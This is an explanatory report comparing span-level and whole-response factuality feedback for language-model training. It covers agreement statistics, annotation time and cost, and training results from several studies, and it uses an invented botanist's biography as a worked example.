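# Marking factual errors span by span or labelling whole responses: cost, agreement and training value

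## Units of factuality feedback and how agreement on them is measured

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes make false statements. Developers try to reduce these errors by training the model further on feedback. A person, or a second model with access to a search engine or stored documents, judges what the first model wrote, and a training method uses that judgment to adjust the model. The judgment can cover the whole response or mark the sentence, claim or few characters that are wrong. Marking specific errors gives the training method more information, but it usually takes more work per response, and two people who agree that a response contains an error can still disagree about where the error starts and stops. Anyone with a fixed annotation budget therefore has to decide whether the extra detail is worth more than a larger number of whole-response labels.

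### One biography, five kinds of label

Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Ilse Varnholt, an invented botanist, and a model answers:

> Ilse Varnholt was a Danish botanist who moved to Aarhus in 1912. She studied mosses and published her first field guide in 1921. She died in Oslo in 1957.

She in fact moved to Aarhus in 1908 and died in Bergen. Everything else is true. Annotators could record those two errors in five ways:

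| Kind of label | What the annotator records |
|---|---|
| Preference pair | A second response, with the right year for Aarhus but the same mistake about Oslo, is better |
| Correct/incorrect verdict | Incorrect |
| Sentence labels | Error; no error; error |
| Claim labels | Eight claims, six of them true; "she moved there in 1912" and "she died in Oslo" are false |
| Error spans | "1912" and "Oslo" |

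The preference pair and the verdict both label whole responses. A preference only compares two responses, so the winner can still contain errors; here it wrongly says that Varnholt died in Oslo. A verdict judges a response on its own, but does not distinguish minor errors from major ones. In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, a set of 4,000 Arabic questions and model answers, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) label a response as hallucinated if it contains a single false claim, even when the main answer is right and only a supporting date or quotation is wrong.

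Sentence labels narrow down where an error is, but a sentence often contains several facts. The first sentence of Varnholt's biography has three true ones (Danish, botanist, moved to Aarhus) and a false year. *FActScore* (2023), a method for scoring model-written biographies, found true and false facts together in 40% of the ChatGPT sentences it examined. It therefore splits the text into claims, short statements that can be checked separately (it calls them atomic facts), and reports the share that a knowledge source supports. Varnholt's biography would score 6/8, or 75%. A model can raise this score by writing less, because the score ignores omissions. A person comparing two whole responses can take omissions into account.

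An error span is a stretch of text with a start and an end. Annotators need a rule for how much to include. Bekhouche and colleagues ask for spans that are "minimal but complete", meaning they include enough text to identify the error but no unrelated correct content. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, a study of errors in image descriptions, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) ask for the fewest characters that someone would have to edit or delete. If a description said "1912" and the correct year was 1908, an annotator who took that literally would mark only "12".

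Span annotations can be converted into coarser labels. If an annotator marks "1912" and "Oslo" as errors, the sentence labels and the verdict on the whole response follow from those marks, but the spans can't be recovered from the verdict "incorrect".

### How each label enters training

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that trains a model directly on preference pairs. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model, without a separate reward model (a model trained on feedback to score new text). Because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, DPO pushes up the probability of every token in the winning biography, including its "Oslo".

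In training, a score or verdict on a whole response becomes a single number, the reward. The older standard method is PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It makes tokens more likely when the reward is higher than expected, and clips the objective so that moving a token's probability far in one update brings no further gain. For text, the reward usually sits on the final token, and a second network, the value model, estimates the expected reward at each earlier point. GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides by the standard deviation and gives the result to every token in the response. If one of four sampled biographies is correct (reward 1) and three are incorrect (reward 0), each token of the correct one receives about +1.73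 and each token of the others about −0.58. In an incorrect biography, a true statement such as "She studied mosses" therefore gets the same −0.58 as an error such as "Oslo".

With a per-segment reward, each sentence or reasoning step gets its own score. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, put each sentence's reward on its last token and run PPO. A false sentence can still lower the credit given to true sentences before it. In the stepwise version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, for example, a token's credit is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) avoids this by giving each sentence's factual reward only to that sentence's tokens, in addition to response-level rewards that all tokens share.

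### Checking finely and placing credit finely

The phrase "fine-grained feedback" can refer to how finely someone checks a response or to how finely the training method then assigns the result to tokens, called credit placement. These are separate choices, and using the same phrase for both makes it easy to attribute an effect of one to the other.

A method can check every claim but still give feedback only on the whole response. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) extract and check all the claims in a long answer, count the supported ones (F) and the total (T), and compute a precision term, F/(T+1). If 27 of 30 claims are supported, this term is 27/31, or about 0.87. They add a term for the amount of correct detail and another for whether the answer beats a reference response, because a model rewarded for precision alone learned to write less. GRPO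 then applies one combined score to the whole answer, so the tokens in the three unsupported claims receive the same credit as the rest.

Chen and colleagues also use claim checks to build preference pairs. They sample ten responses per prompt, check the claims in each, and choose the pair with the widest gap in precision among those of similar length. If each response contained thirty claims, a single preference pair would require three hundred claim checks. The verifier (the model that judges whether a claim has support) assesses each claim separately, but DPO uses only which of the two responses was preferred.

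*S2T-RLHF* (2026) instead starts from one reward for the whole response, divides it among the sentences with weights that add up to one, and divides each sentence's share among its tokens. No one has checked the individual sentences. The reward for the whole response also sets the direction of the update for every sentence, so in a penalised biography the true sentence about mosses can receive a smaller penalty but never a reward.

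*FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses fine-grained units both for checking facts and for assigning credit. It extracts claims from a model's reasoning, traces each claim back to the tokens that expressed it and adjusts the credit of those tokens according to the verdict. If removing the most relevant piece of evidence barely changes the verifier's score, the verdict is considered unreliable and given less weight. One experiment kept the same claim checks but spread the resulting credit over the whole sentence, and the average score on four factuality benchmarks fell from 25.36 to 24.40. This design isolates the effect of credit placement, although a drop of about one point on one small model (3 billion parameters) is weak evidence of the effect's size.

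### Agreement on labels

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. It flatters them whenever one label dominates, since two people who called every sentence correct without reading any would agree perfectly. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, defines it,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

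where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement to expect if each annotator handed out labels at random in his or her usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

In the study by Wu and colleagues, two workers agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error 92% of the time. Of the sentences used to train their factuality reward model, 32% had an error label. If each worker marks 32% of sentences as containing an error, chance agreement is 0.32² + 0.68² ≈ 0.565, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.565)/(1 − 0.565) ≈ 0.82. This estimate combines figures from two different sets of sentences. The training set also left out sentences whose only fault was irrelevance or repetition, so both the share of factual errors among all sentences and kappa are probably lower.

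How much lower depends heavily on how rare errors are. The table below holds raw agreement at 92% and changes only the error rate, for two annotators who each mark the same number of sentences out of 100:

| Sentences each annotator marks | Marked by both | Marked by only one | Marked by neither | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 28 | 8 | 64 | 92% | 0.82 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 86 | 92% | 0.56 |
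| 5 | 1 | 8 | 91 | 92% | 0.16 |

In the bottom row, the annotators have one error in common and eight that only one of them marked. Some researchers regard the low kappa as a defect of the measure, and James lists alternatives that are less affected by unbalanced labels. Mickus and colleagues, who compare sets of text with different error rates, use a "free-marginal" coefficient that fixes chance agreement at 50% for a yes/no label. It would give 0.84 in all three rows. That helps in comparing datasets, but the 0.16 seems a more useful warning for training on error marks, because the model learns from the marks and the annotators share hardly any. Kappa can also fall as models improve and errors become rarer, even if raw agreement stays the same.

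Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. For each item it takes the share of annotator pairs that agree (if two of three mark an error, one pair in three agrees), averages over items and corrects for chance using the pooled label frequencies. It requires the same number of labels on every item. Krippendorff's alpha drops that requirement and works from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

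Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can be computed with missing labels, and it can count a small difference on a rating scale as less disagreement than a large one. For two annotators and unordered categories, alpha is close to Cohen's kappa. James calls the two equivalent, but alpha pools the annotators' label frequencies and adjusts for small samples.

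### Agreement on spans

Kappa needs a fixed list of items that both annotators labelled, such as sentences. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) points out that free highlighting provides no such list, because annotators choose how many spans to mark and where, and there is no natural count of the spans that both left unmarked. Most studies measure overlap instead. Intersection over union (IoU, also called the Jaccard index) divides the characters that both annotators marked by the characters that at least one of them marked. Character-level F1 divides twice the shared characters by the sum of the two annotators' totals.

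Suppose one annotator marks "1912" in Varnholt's biography and another marks "in 1912". The spans have four and seven characters, counting the space, and share four, so their IoU is 4/7, or 0.57, and their F1 is 8/11, or 0.73. Yet both annotators have found the same error, and converting their spans into sentence labels gives complete agreement.

Scores for this pair vary even more under other conventions, so a span score is hard to interpret without knowing which convention produced it. A rule that accepts only identical spans gives 0. *BAIT* (2026), a dataset of passages in news articles that may trigger readers' cognitive biases, computes F1 over words, which would give 2/3. *ClaimPT* (2026), a dataset of claims in Portuguese news, lets boundaries differ by up to four characters and would count the pair as a match.

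Part of the spread in agreement scores arises only because studies use different metrics. For the same overlap, F1 = 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so F1 is higher than IoU except at 0 and 1, where they are equal. *ClaimPT* reports a Jaccard index (another name for IoU) of 33.65% and an F1 of 0.50 for its claims, which both express the same level of agreement.

Neither number corrects for chance, so two annotators who each highlight most of a text will overlap a good deal regardless of their judgments. A kappa and an F1 are therefore not comparable. *BAIT* reports an average kappa of 0.53 for whole articles and an average F1 of 0.50 for spans, but the small gap is almost no evidence of which task its annotators did more consistently. Some span measures do correct for chance. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) uses a version of Krippendorff's alpha that runs over character positions,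 and *LLMs as Span Annotators* uses gamma, which first aligns the two sets of spans. Responses without errors also need a convention, because IoU is zero divided by zero when neither annotator marks anything. *LLMs as Span Annotators* handles these cases with a separate score, which is 1 if both annotators marked nothing and falls with each span that only one of them added.

All of these coefficients measure consistency. James stresses that they do not establish that the labels are right. Two annotators who consult the same faulty encyclopedia will agree on the wrong label for a claim about Varnholt's death.

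A buyer of feedback needs to know three things about each kind of label. The first is how many annotator minutes or verifier calls (single runs of the verifier) it takes per response. The second is how consistently people or models produce it, by which measure and at what error rate. The third is how much more truthful a model becomes for each dollar spent on it, compared with a dollar spent on whole-response labels. The third can't be inferred from the first two, since a consistent, easily produced verdict on a response with thirty claims may teach the model very little about which claim was false.

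## Two studies that collected both error spans and preference judgments

The claim that detailed feedback takes no longer to collect than preferences comes from Wu and colleagues, who gave the same workers both jobs and found that each took about 6 minutes per question. Two years later, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, timed both jobs on longer responses and found that marking spans took 9% longer. Both teams also trained models on each kind of label, and the models trained on detailed feedback performed better. Neither team set out to measure how long it takes to mark false statements alone, so both the times and the training results need some interpretation.

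### Six minutes for either task

Wu and colleagues used ambiguous factual questions, such as when the Rams (an American football team) moved to St. Louis. Each question came with Wikipedia passages containing the relevant facts, so nobody had to search for evidence. T5-large, a small language model by today's standards, generated the responses after training on 1,000 example answers. The team recruited annotators through a five-question test on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, reviewing about 70 attempts and choosing 15 people. They gave feedback on responses to 2,853 training questions and 500 development questions.

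For the detailed feedback, a worker read one response and marked every span that was irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, contradicted by the passages or absent from them. For a contradicted fact, the worker also had to identify the passage sentence that contradicted it. The worker then listed passage sentences with information missing from the response, and rewrote the response to fix all the errors and omissions. For the preference feedback, a worker read four responses to the same question and compared all six pairs, with ties allowed. Workers were supposed to weigh every error they noticed but did not have to mark any.

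Both jobs took about 6 minutes per question and paid $1.65 on average, or $16.50 an hour. The team set the same rate for both, $1.50 per question plus 30 cents if there were three or more passages to read, so the equal pay is not separate evidence of equal effort. The 6 minutes is a rounded average, with no breakdown by step.

So fully marking and rewriting one response took as long as making six comparisons among four responses. A single comparison requires reading the same passages but only two responses. It would presumably take less than 6 minutes, but more than 1 minute, since the six comparisons shared the reading. A buyer who wants one comparison per question could therefore cover more questions than the 6-minute figure implies. A buyer who wants only error marks could also save time by dropping the rewrite and the search for missing information, but how the two savings compare is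 unknown.

Irrelevance, repetition and incoherence made up 76% of the error spans, and factual errors only 24%. Workers were instructed not to check facts inside a span they had already marked as irrelevant, which saved some time but left some false statements without a factual label. Workers on both tasks also saw a human-written answer for reference. Wu and colleagues included it to keep their comparison with other training methods fair, and say that annotators would not need it in practice. However, the work would probably be slower without it or without the passages.

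### Agreement, and why the labels became coarser

A second worker also annotated 300 responses. The two workers' spans rarely had exactly the same boundaries, but they agreed 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error. For irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, they agreed on 83% of sub-sentences, the stretches between commas or semicolons. For 85% of responses, they agreed on whether information was missing.

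The span boundaries varied so much that the team turned the factual error spans into sentence labels before training, so the reward model never learned which words were wrong. For factual errors, the study therefore tested sentence-level feedback, although people often cite it as evidence for span-level feedback. A buyer who plans to train the same way could ask for sentence labels from the start, but a worker probably still has to find the wrong words to know that a sentence is false.

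Wu and colleagues also write that workers agreed more on each type of detailed feedback than on the pairwise comparisons, but they give no agreement figure for the comparisons. A lower raw percentage for comparisons could come entirely from lower chance agreement. Workers declared a tie in about 12% of comparisons. If the rest split evenly between the two responses, two people choosing at random at those rates would agree about 40% of the time, compared with about 56% for the sentence labels.

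Other studies make it plausible that preferences are hard to agree on. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, asked specialists in seven fields to mark errors in pairs of answers, one written by a Reddit user and one by GPT-4, and to choose the better answer. On the roughly 15% of pairs used to check agreement, Krippendorff's alpha for that choice averaged 0.36, ranging from 0.01 in physics to 0.59 in law. The specialists chose GPT-4's answer 81% of the time. For the same rate of agreement, alpha is lower when one option is chosen much more often, so an alpha of 0.36 is compatible with specialists making the same choice in about four pairs out of five.

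### Reward models with different starting points

Wu and colleagues trained three reward models on the detailed feedback and one on the preferences. The last column below shows how often guessing the same label every time would be right if the development data had the same mix of labels as the training data.

| What the reward model judges | Training labels | Accuracy | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
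| Factual error in a sentence | 5,011 sentences, 1,600 with an error | 77.8% | about 68% |
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence in a sub-sentence | 15,438 sub-sentences, 7,379 with an error | 69.6% | about 52% |
| Which of two responses is more complete | 6,821 pairs | 70.9% | 50% |
| Which of two responses workers preferred | 14,981 pairs | 57.2% | 50% |

The authors take the preference model's low accuracy as evidence that overall judgments are more ambiguous. The gap between the factuality model's 77.8% and the preference model's 57.2% exaggerates the difference, because a factuality model that always answered "no error" would already be right about two times in three. Compared with always giving the same answer, the factuality model gains 10 points and the preference model 7, so the first avoids about 30% of the mistakes that constant guessing would make and the second about 14%.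 The detailed labels still look easier to learn from, but by much less than 20 points.

The completeness model is a closer match for the preference model because it also picks one of two responses, and it is right 70.9% of the time. But a program, not a worker, chose between the responses in its training pairs. The program matched each worker's rewrite to sentences in the passages, then scored four new responses by how well they covered the same sentences. Labels that follow a fixed rule are probably easier to predict than people's choices. The rewrites were still useful, because the program needed them to make these pairs.

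### Training on equal annotation time

The team then trained T5-large with PPO. One version received the preference model's score at the end of each response. The other received +1 or −1 from the factuality and relevance models for each sentence and sub-sentence, and a completeness score at the end. A third model learned without feedback, from human-written answers to all the training questions, which take about 15 minutes each to write. ROUGE, in the last column, measures word overlap with a human-written answer.

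| Model | Sentences judged free of factual errors | Sub-sentences judged relevant | Completeness score | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.9% | 51.3% | −0.053 | 48.96 |
| After preference training | 78.1% | 48.2% | 0.101 | 49.84 |
| After detailed-feedback training | 81.6% | 51.3% | 0.139 | 49.93 |
| Trained on all human-written answers | 75.6% | 50.8% | 0.044 | 49.63 |

Preference training achieved almost half of the factuality gain (3.2 points out of 6.7), even though its reward model was only 7 points better than chance. The first three columns are biased towards the detailed feedback, though, because that version was trained to score well on the same reward models that produced these scores. If it learned to exploit their mistakes, its score would rise without the text becoming more accurate. On ROUGE, which does not depend on those models, the two versions are 0.09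 points apart.

The human evaluation is better evidence. The same group of workers marked errors in responses to 200 test questions and found fewer factual errors after detailed-feedback training than after preference training, which had itself substantially reduced factual errors from the starting model. Workers also judged the detailed-feedback response more complete than the preference-trained one in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the other 71%. That is 39 wins to 19 losses. If the versions were equally complete, a split this uneven would arise by chance a little over 1% of the time.

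The two kinds of feedback also cost about the same. Both covered the same 2,853 questions at about 6 minutes each, so each took roughly 285 hours and cost about $4,700. The detailed feedback produced the more truthful model, but it had several advantages: workers judged factual accuracy separately from relevance and completeness, the training method rewarded individual sentences, and the rewrites supplied extra data. Wu and colleagues did not try asking workers which of two responses contained fewer factual errors, which would have made the question more specific while still labelling whole responses. Their result therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from locating the errors.

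The detailed version also had adjustable weights on its three rewards, which the preference version lacked. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the factuality score from 76.0% to 86.0% and the average response length from 75 to 110 tokens. The 3.5-point advantage in the table comes from a weight of 0.3. At 0.4, the model scored lower on factuality than the preference-trained one. When relevance had less weight, the model referred to more of the supplied passages, and text taken from a passage is rarely false when checked against it. The benefit may be smaller for a model that has no such passages to copy from.

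The factuality labels themselves affected the result. When the team removed the factuality reward and kept the rewards for relevance and completeness, the share of sentences judged free of factual errors on the development questions fell to 64.0%, below the starting model's 73.5%. The model had started to answer without drawing on the passages, and it made up facts. The drop is a reason to collect factuality labels of some kind even when annotators are already marking other faults.

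A separate experiment in the same study tested the effect of credit placement alone, using toxicity instead of factual errors. An existing toxicity classifier scored text from GPT-2 either once at the end or after every sentence, with each sentence rewarded or penalised for the change it made to the score. The worst toxicity score among four continuations per prompt, averaged across prompts, fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one reward for the whole text and to 0.081 with sentence-level rewards. The classifier was the same in both cases, so placing credit more finely helped, though it required more classifier runs. However, a classifier can usually detect toxicity from the words alone, which isn't enough to determine whether Varnholt moved in 1908 or 1912.

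### Nine per cent more time for spans

CH-Wang and colleagues used harder questions and longer responses. They had GPT-4.1 write demanding requests based on documents (Yelp reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and papers on AI), such as a request to design a staff training programme based on a restaurant review. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, generated two responses to each request. Four annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in both responses, ticked reasons from a list and then chose the better response. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked spans and 0.5 liked spans per response, and ticked 3.8 reasons per span.

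With outliers removed, the full procedure took 455 seconds per pair of responses, compared with 419 for a plain A/B choice. The authors think the difference is small because an annotator comparing two long responses has to read them carefully and think of reasons anyway, so recording those reasons adds little time. They cite a similar finding from *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007), which asked people labelling texts to highlight the evidence for each label. However, highlighting evidence for a decision is less work than finding every error, because a few good examples are enough.

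Even so, 36 seconds is surprisingly little. A pair of responses had about ten marked spans and about 40 ticked reasons in total, which leaves about three and a half seconds to select each span and tick nearly four boxes. Perhaps the annotators chose between the responses faster once their marks were on the screen, which would have offset part of the marking time. Differences between annotators or in how much practice they had could also have affected the two averages. The paper does not describe how the team timed the plain A/B choices.

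The spans were also long, averaging roughly 80 words (about 115,000 highlighted words in 1,448 spans). Selecting a passage that long is quicker than deciding whether to mark an error as "1912" or "in 1912".

The most important limitation for factuality feedback is that the annotators were judging general quality. "Factually wrong" was one of 19 reasons they could give for disliking a span. Two others were citing the wrong source and misrepresenting a source, and most of the rest concerned problems such as wordiness, tone or lack of depth. CH-Wang and colleagues do not report how often annotators chose each reason. They told annotators to "briefly skim" the source document, so annotators could easily miss a false statement that sounded reasonable. The extra 9% therefore covers recording what readers disliked. Checking the statements in two long responses against a document would take additional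 time, which this study did not measure.

Agreement followed the same pattern as in the earlier study. On a shared set of 100 items labelled by all four annotators, Fleiss' kappa for the A/B choice was 0.47, which means that two annotators picked the same response about 74% of the time if each response was equally likely to win. Agreement on exact spans and reasons was negligible. The authors treat this variation as information about the range of people's preferences rather than as real disagreement, because annotators did not have to mark every fault and might well have endorsed marks that someone else made.

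That position is reasonable for tone or length, where readers want different things, but harder to accept for factual errors. If one annotator marks a statement as false and another passes over it, at least one of them has made a mistake or missed something, and training on both sets of marks teaches the model contradictory lessons. However, exact matching is a very strict test for 80-word spans, and the study reports no overlap score to show how many mismatches were near misses.

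### From marked spans to preference pairs

CH-Wang and colleagues used the spans to build preference pairs rather than training a reward model on them. They gave the same Llama model the marked response, the annotator's reasons and the source document, and asked it to fix one disliked span at a time, from left to right. A response with four disliked spans therefore produced four revised versions. They paired each revision with the version before it and treated the later one as better. They note that an intermediate version could be worse than the one before it, for example because its style had become inconsistent, and no person checked whether every edit was an improvement.

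The paper's claim that the full procedure is more than nine times faster per pair is based on counting each edit as a training pair. A plain A/B choice takes 419 seconds and yields one pair. The full procedure takes 455 seconds and yields an average of 10.4 pairs, one from the A/B choice and 4.7 from edits to each of the two responses. That is about 44 seconds per pair, 9.6 times faster than the plain choice.

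The authors caution against just counting pairs, since some kinds may teach the model more than others, and their method did not train on the A/B choice. They point instead to an increase in Elo score from 1612 to 1634, which they attribute to the 9% increase in annotation time. But the 1612 score comes from a model trained on complete rewrites, which require the same span annotations. The model trained on A/B choices scored 1465, so the gain over that model was larger than this comparison suggests.

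Elo ratings summarise many head-to-head comparisons as one number per model. Four people made 263 comparisons of responses to 40 new prompts, and a GPT-4-based judge made another 2,898 on 138 prompts. The brackets give 95% intervals for each model's difference from the best one.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama model) | – | 1383 (−305 to −71) | 1355 (−314 to −223) |
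| Final rewrites, imitated directly | – | 1377 (−310 to −70) | 1353 (−313 to −234) |
| A/B choices | 277 | 1465 (−247 to −4) | 1376 (−291 to −207) |
| Original and version with the first span fixed | 277 | 1525 (−183 to +52) | 1435 (−232 to −147) |
| Original and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 (−155 to +52) | 1617 (−57 to +31) |
| Successive versions, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 (−120 to +105) | 1602 (−76 to +28) |
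| Successive versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

Human judges rated the best model 169 points above the A/B model, which means its response would win about 73% of comparisons between the two. The interval runs from 4 to 247 points, or from 51% to 81% of comparisons, so the human judgments barely rule out that the models are equal. The seven models form 21 possible pairs, and each pair received only about a dozen human comparisons. The GPT-4 judge gave the best model a larger and much clearer advantage, but it also judged general quality.

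Little of the gain came from having more pairs. When the team cut the successive versions from 1,303 pairs to 277, the human rating fell only from 1634 to 1620, well within the noise. Using only the original and the final rewrite, also with 277 pairs, gave 1612. Fixing only the first disliked span gave 1525. Most of the benefit seems to come from showing the model a response and an improved version of it, and the "nine times faster" figure is little help in predicting how much better the trained model will be.

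It is unclear how much the human marks contributed to those improved versions, because Llama also had the source document and an instruction to improve the text. The study did not have Llama rewrite the same responses without any marks, or with a single comment on the whole response, which would show what the spans added. The authors say they have not yet tried having a model supply the span feedback.

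The training methods differed too. The A/B model started from the original Llama model and used DPO. The models trained on edits started from the version that had imitated the final rewrites, and they used a DPO variant suited to pairs of very similar responses. Neither difference looks decisive, because imitating the rewrites brought no gain by itself (1377 against 1383) and the team chose the training loss for each kind of data by its results on separate validation data. They also found that plain DPO could produce degenerate text when trained on successive edits, so a buyer who collects this kind of data can't assume a standard training method will work.

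### What 100 hours would buy

The two studies give quite different answers to someone with 100 hours of annotator time. The table scales their averages to that budget.

| Study and kind of feedback | Material covered | Labels obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, detailed | 1,000 responses to 1,000 questions | About 560 sentences with a factual error and 1,200 with no error, plus relevance marks, missing information and 1,000 rewrites |
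| Wu and colleagues, preferences | 4,000 responses to 1,000 questions | 6,000 comparisons, about 5,250 of them with a winner |
| CH-Wang and colleagues, full procedure | 791 pairs of responses | 791 A/B choices and about 7,400 disliked spans |
| CH-Wang and colleagues, A/B choices only | 859 pairs of responses | 859 A/B choices |

In the first study, collecting detailed feedback means giving up 6,000 comparisons. These carry less information than their number suggests, since six consistent comparisons of four responses amount to a single ranking. In the second study, it means giving up only 68 A/B choices. Another 68 choices seem unlikely to have closed a gap of 169 Elo points, so the spans look worthwhile for general quality, provided the 36-second difference is reliable.

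The annotation budgets in the second study are less certain than they appear in the table. CH-Wang and colleagues count 277 annotated responses, which would make about 139 pairs, yet they report training the A/B model on 277 pairs. If annotators did compare 277 pairs at 419 seconds each, the A/B data took about 32 hours and the span data about 18. Span feedback would then have outperformed A/B feedback with a little over half the annotation time.

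Only the first study allows an estimate of the time and money spent per factual error found. It took 100 hours and $1,650 to find about 560 false sentences, or roughly 11 minutes and $3 each. Those figures include work on relevance, missing information and rewriting, so a project that checked only facts might spend less. But the responses came from a weak model, which made a factual error in about a third of the sentences used for factuality training. If a better model made a tenth as many errors and workers still took 6 minutes per response, they would find about 56 false sentences in the same 100 hours, at almost $30 each.

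## Time studies of human error marking

Wu and colleagues timed a complete job at 6 minutes and CH-Wang and colleagues at 455 seconds, but neither total shows which part of the work took the time. Someone marking factual errors has to read the response, find evidence, judge each statement and decide where each error starts and stops. Some projects also ask for an error category or a correction. Other studies that timed or priced some of these steps suggest that marking an error takes seconds, whereas finding the evidence for a single claim can take minutes.

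### Marking and categorising errors

Zaidan and colleagues, whom CH-Wang and colleagues cite on how little work marking adds, measured a much larger increase in time than 9%. Two of the authors and two paid students classified film reviews as positive or negative, with and without highlighting the reasons. With highlighting, the job took three of them 1.6 to 2.4 times as long and the fourth 4.5 times as long. Zaidan and colleagues considered the extra time small because people marked an average of 5 to 11 reasons per review, and because doing both tasks together was faster than doing them separately.

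The extra time works out to roughly 5 to 13 seconds per highlighted reason. At that rate, marking the ten or so spans per pair of responses in CH-Wang and colleagues' study would have added 50 seconds to a little over two minutes, rather than the 36 seconds it did add. The proportions of added time differ so much mainly because classifying a review took only 0.5 to 1.7 minutes, while comparing two long responses took about seven minutes. Zaidan and colleagues also let annotators skim plot summaries, so a search for every error would probably take longer.

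A classifier trained with the highlights reached 92.2% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for one trained on the same reviews without them. In the same annotation time, however, annotators could have labelled about twice as many reviews without highlighting.

Categorising errors takes extra time, which researchers have measured in machine translation. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained experts mark each error, rate its severity and assign it a category such as terminology or style. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a simpler scheme (ESA) without categories. ESA annotators mark errors as minor or major, then give the whole segment a score from 0 to 100. The researchers tried both schemes on the same English–German translations from 12 systems and a human translator.

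The median time per segment was 38 seconds with MQM and 29 with ESA. Averaging each annotator's median gives 49 and 34 seconds. Dropping the categories probably saved slightly more time than the difference between these times, because the ESA annotators also had to choose a score. The MQM experts earned twice the hourly wage of the ESA annotators, who were translators or bilingual speakers. Together, the shorter time and lower wage cut the labour cost by a little over 60%, mostly because of the wage.

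ESA also looked more consistent. The correlation between two groups' scores was 0.48 with ESA and 0.28 with MQM. But the two ESA groups used the same software, whereas the MQM figure compares the new annotations with an older campaign that used different software. When the same people repeated their work two months later, ESA was higher on one correlation measure (0.40 against 0.19) and MQM was higher on another (0.21 against 0.15).

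To test whether annotators catch errors, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words. MQM annotators marked the damaged text 76% of the time, and ESA annotators 56%. The ESA annotators usually noticed something was wrong, since they gave the damaged version a lower score in 86% of cases. Those scores are good enough for ranking translation systems, but a training method that relies on the marks would treat the unmarked nonsense as correct.

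Some of ESA's speed may therefore come from annotators marking fewer errors. Thoroughness can vary widely even under a single scheme. The older MQM campaign recorded 3.37 errors per segment, and the new one recorded 0.53. Time per segment is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the errors the annotators found.

A factuality project could probably also save time by not asking for categories that its training method won't use. The saving would be a smaller share of the total time, though, because fact-checkers have to find evidence. A translator has the source text on screen and needs nothing else, so 10 or 15 seconds is a large part of the job.

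### Judging a summary clause by clause

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared judgments of whole summaries with judgments of their clauses. It used 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers, averaging more than 200 words each. Three people rated how faithful each summary was to its source, on a scale of 1 to 100 for the stories and a five-point scale for the papers. Three others judged whether the source supported each clause, and the share of supported clauses was the summary's score. The table shows the average standard deviation between annotators' scores for the same summary, with all scores converted to a 100-point scale.

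| Summaries | Rating of the whole summary | Average of clause judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with limits on copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The clause-based scores varied much less than the whole-summary ratings and gave more precise results when the team used them to test automatic metrics. For the biomedical papers, the confidence intervals for the metrics' correlations with human scores averaged 0.15 wide with clause-based scores and 0.35 with whole-summary ratings. Both methods ranked the summarisation systems in the same order.

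Part of the improvement comes from averaging twenty or so yes/no judgments from each annotator, which partly cancels out individual mistakes. Clause judgments also avoid differences in how people use a rating scale, where one person's 70 may be another's 50. Preference pairs avoid those differences too, because the same person compares both responses. The study therefore supports clause judgments over ratings, but it provides little evidence on whether they are more consistent than preferences.

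Krishna and colleagues then tested whether annotators could judge only some of the clauses. They discarded judgments at random and compared the resulting scores with the full ones. With half the clauses, Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two lists rank the same items, was between 0.78 and 0.89. Ignoring ties, this means about 89% to 94% of summary pairs stayed in the same order. The standard deviation between annotators rose by 30% to 40%, close to the 41% expected from halving the number of independent judgments. With 30% or fewer of the clauses, whole-summary ratings were more consistent for the biomedical papers.

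Judging half the clauses takes more than half the time, however. In a separate experiment with planted errors in story summaries, the median time was 41.4 seconds per clause overall but 115.6 seconds for the first five clauses of a summary, when annotators were still getting to know the story. If those times are typical, a summary with 20 clauses takes about 20 minutes and ten of its clauses take about 13, or two-thirds of the time. The saving could be even smaller, because the stories averaged about 5,200 words and almost all the annotators who answered a questionnaire said they needed to read the entire source first. If most of that reading time was counted under the first clause, much of it would not show in the medians.

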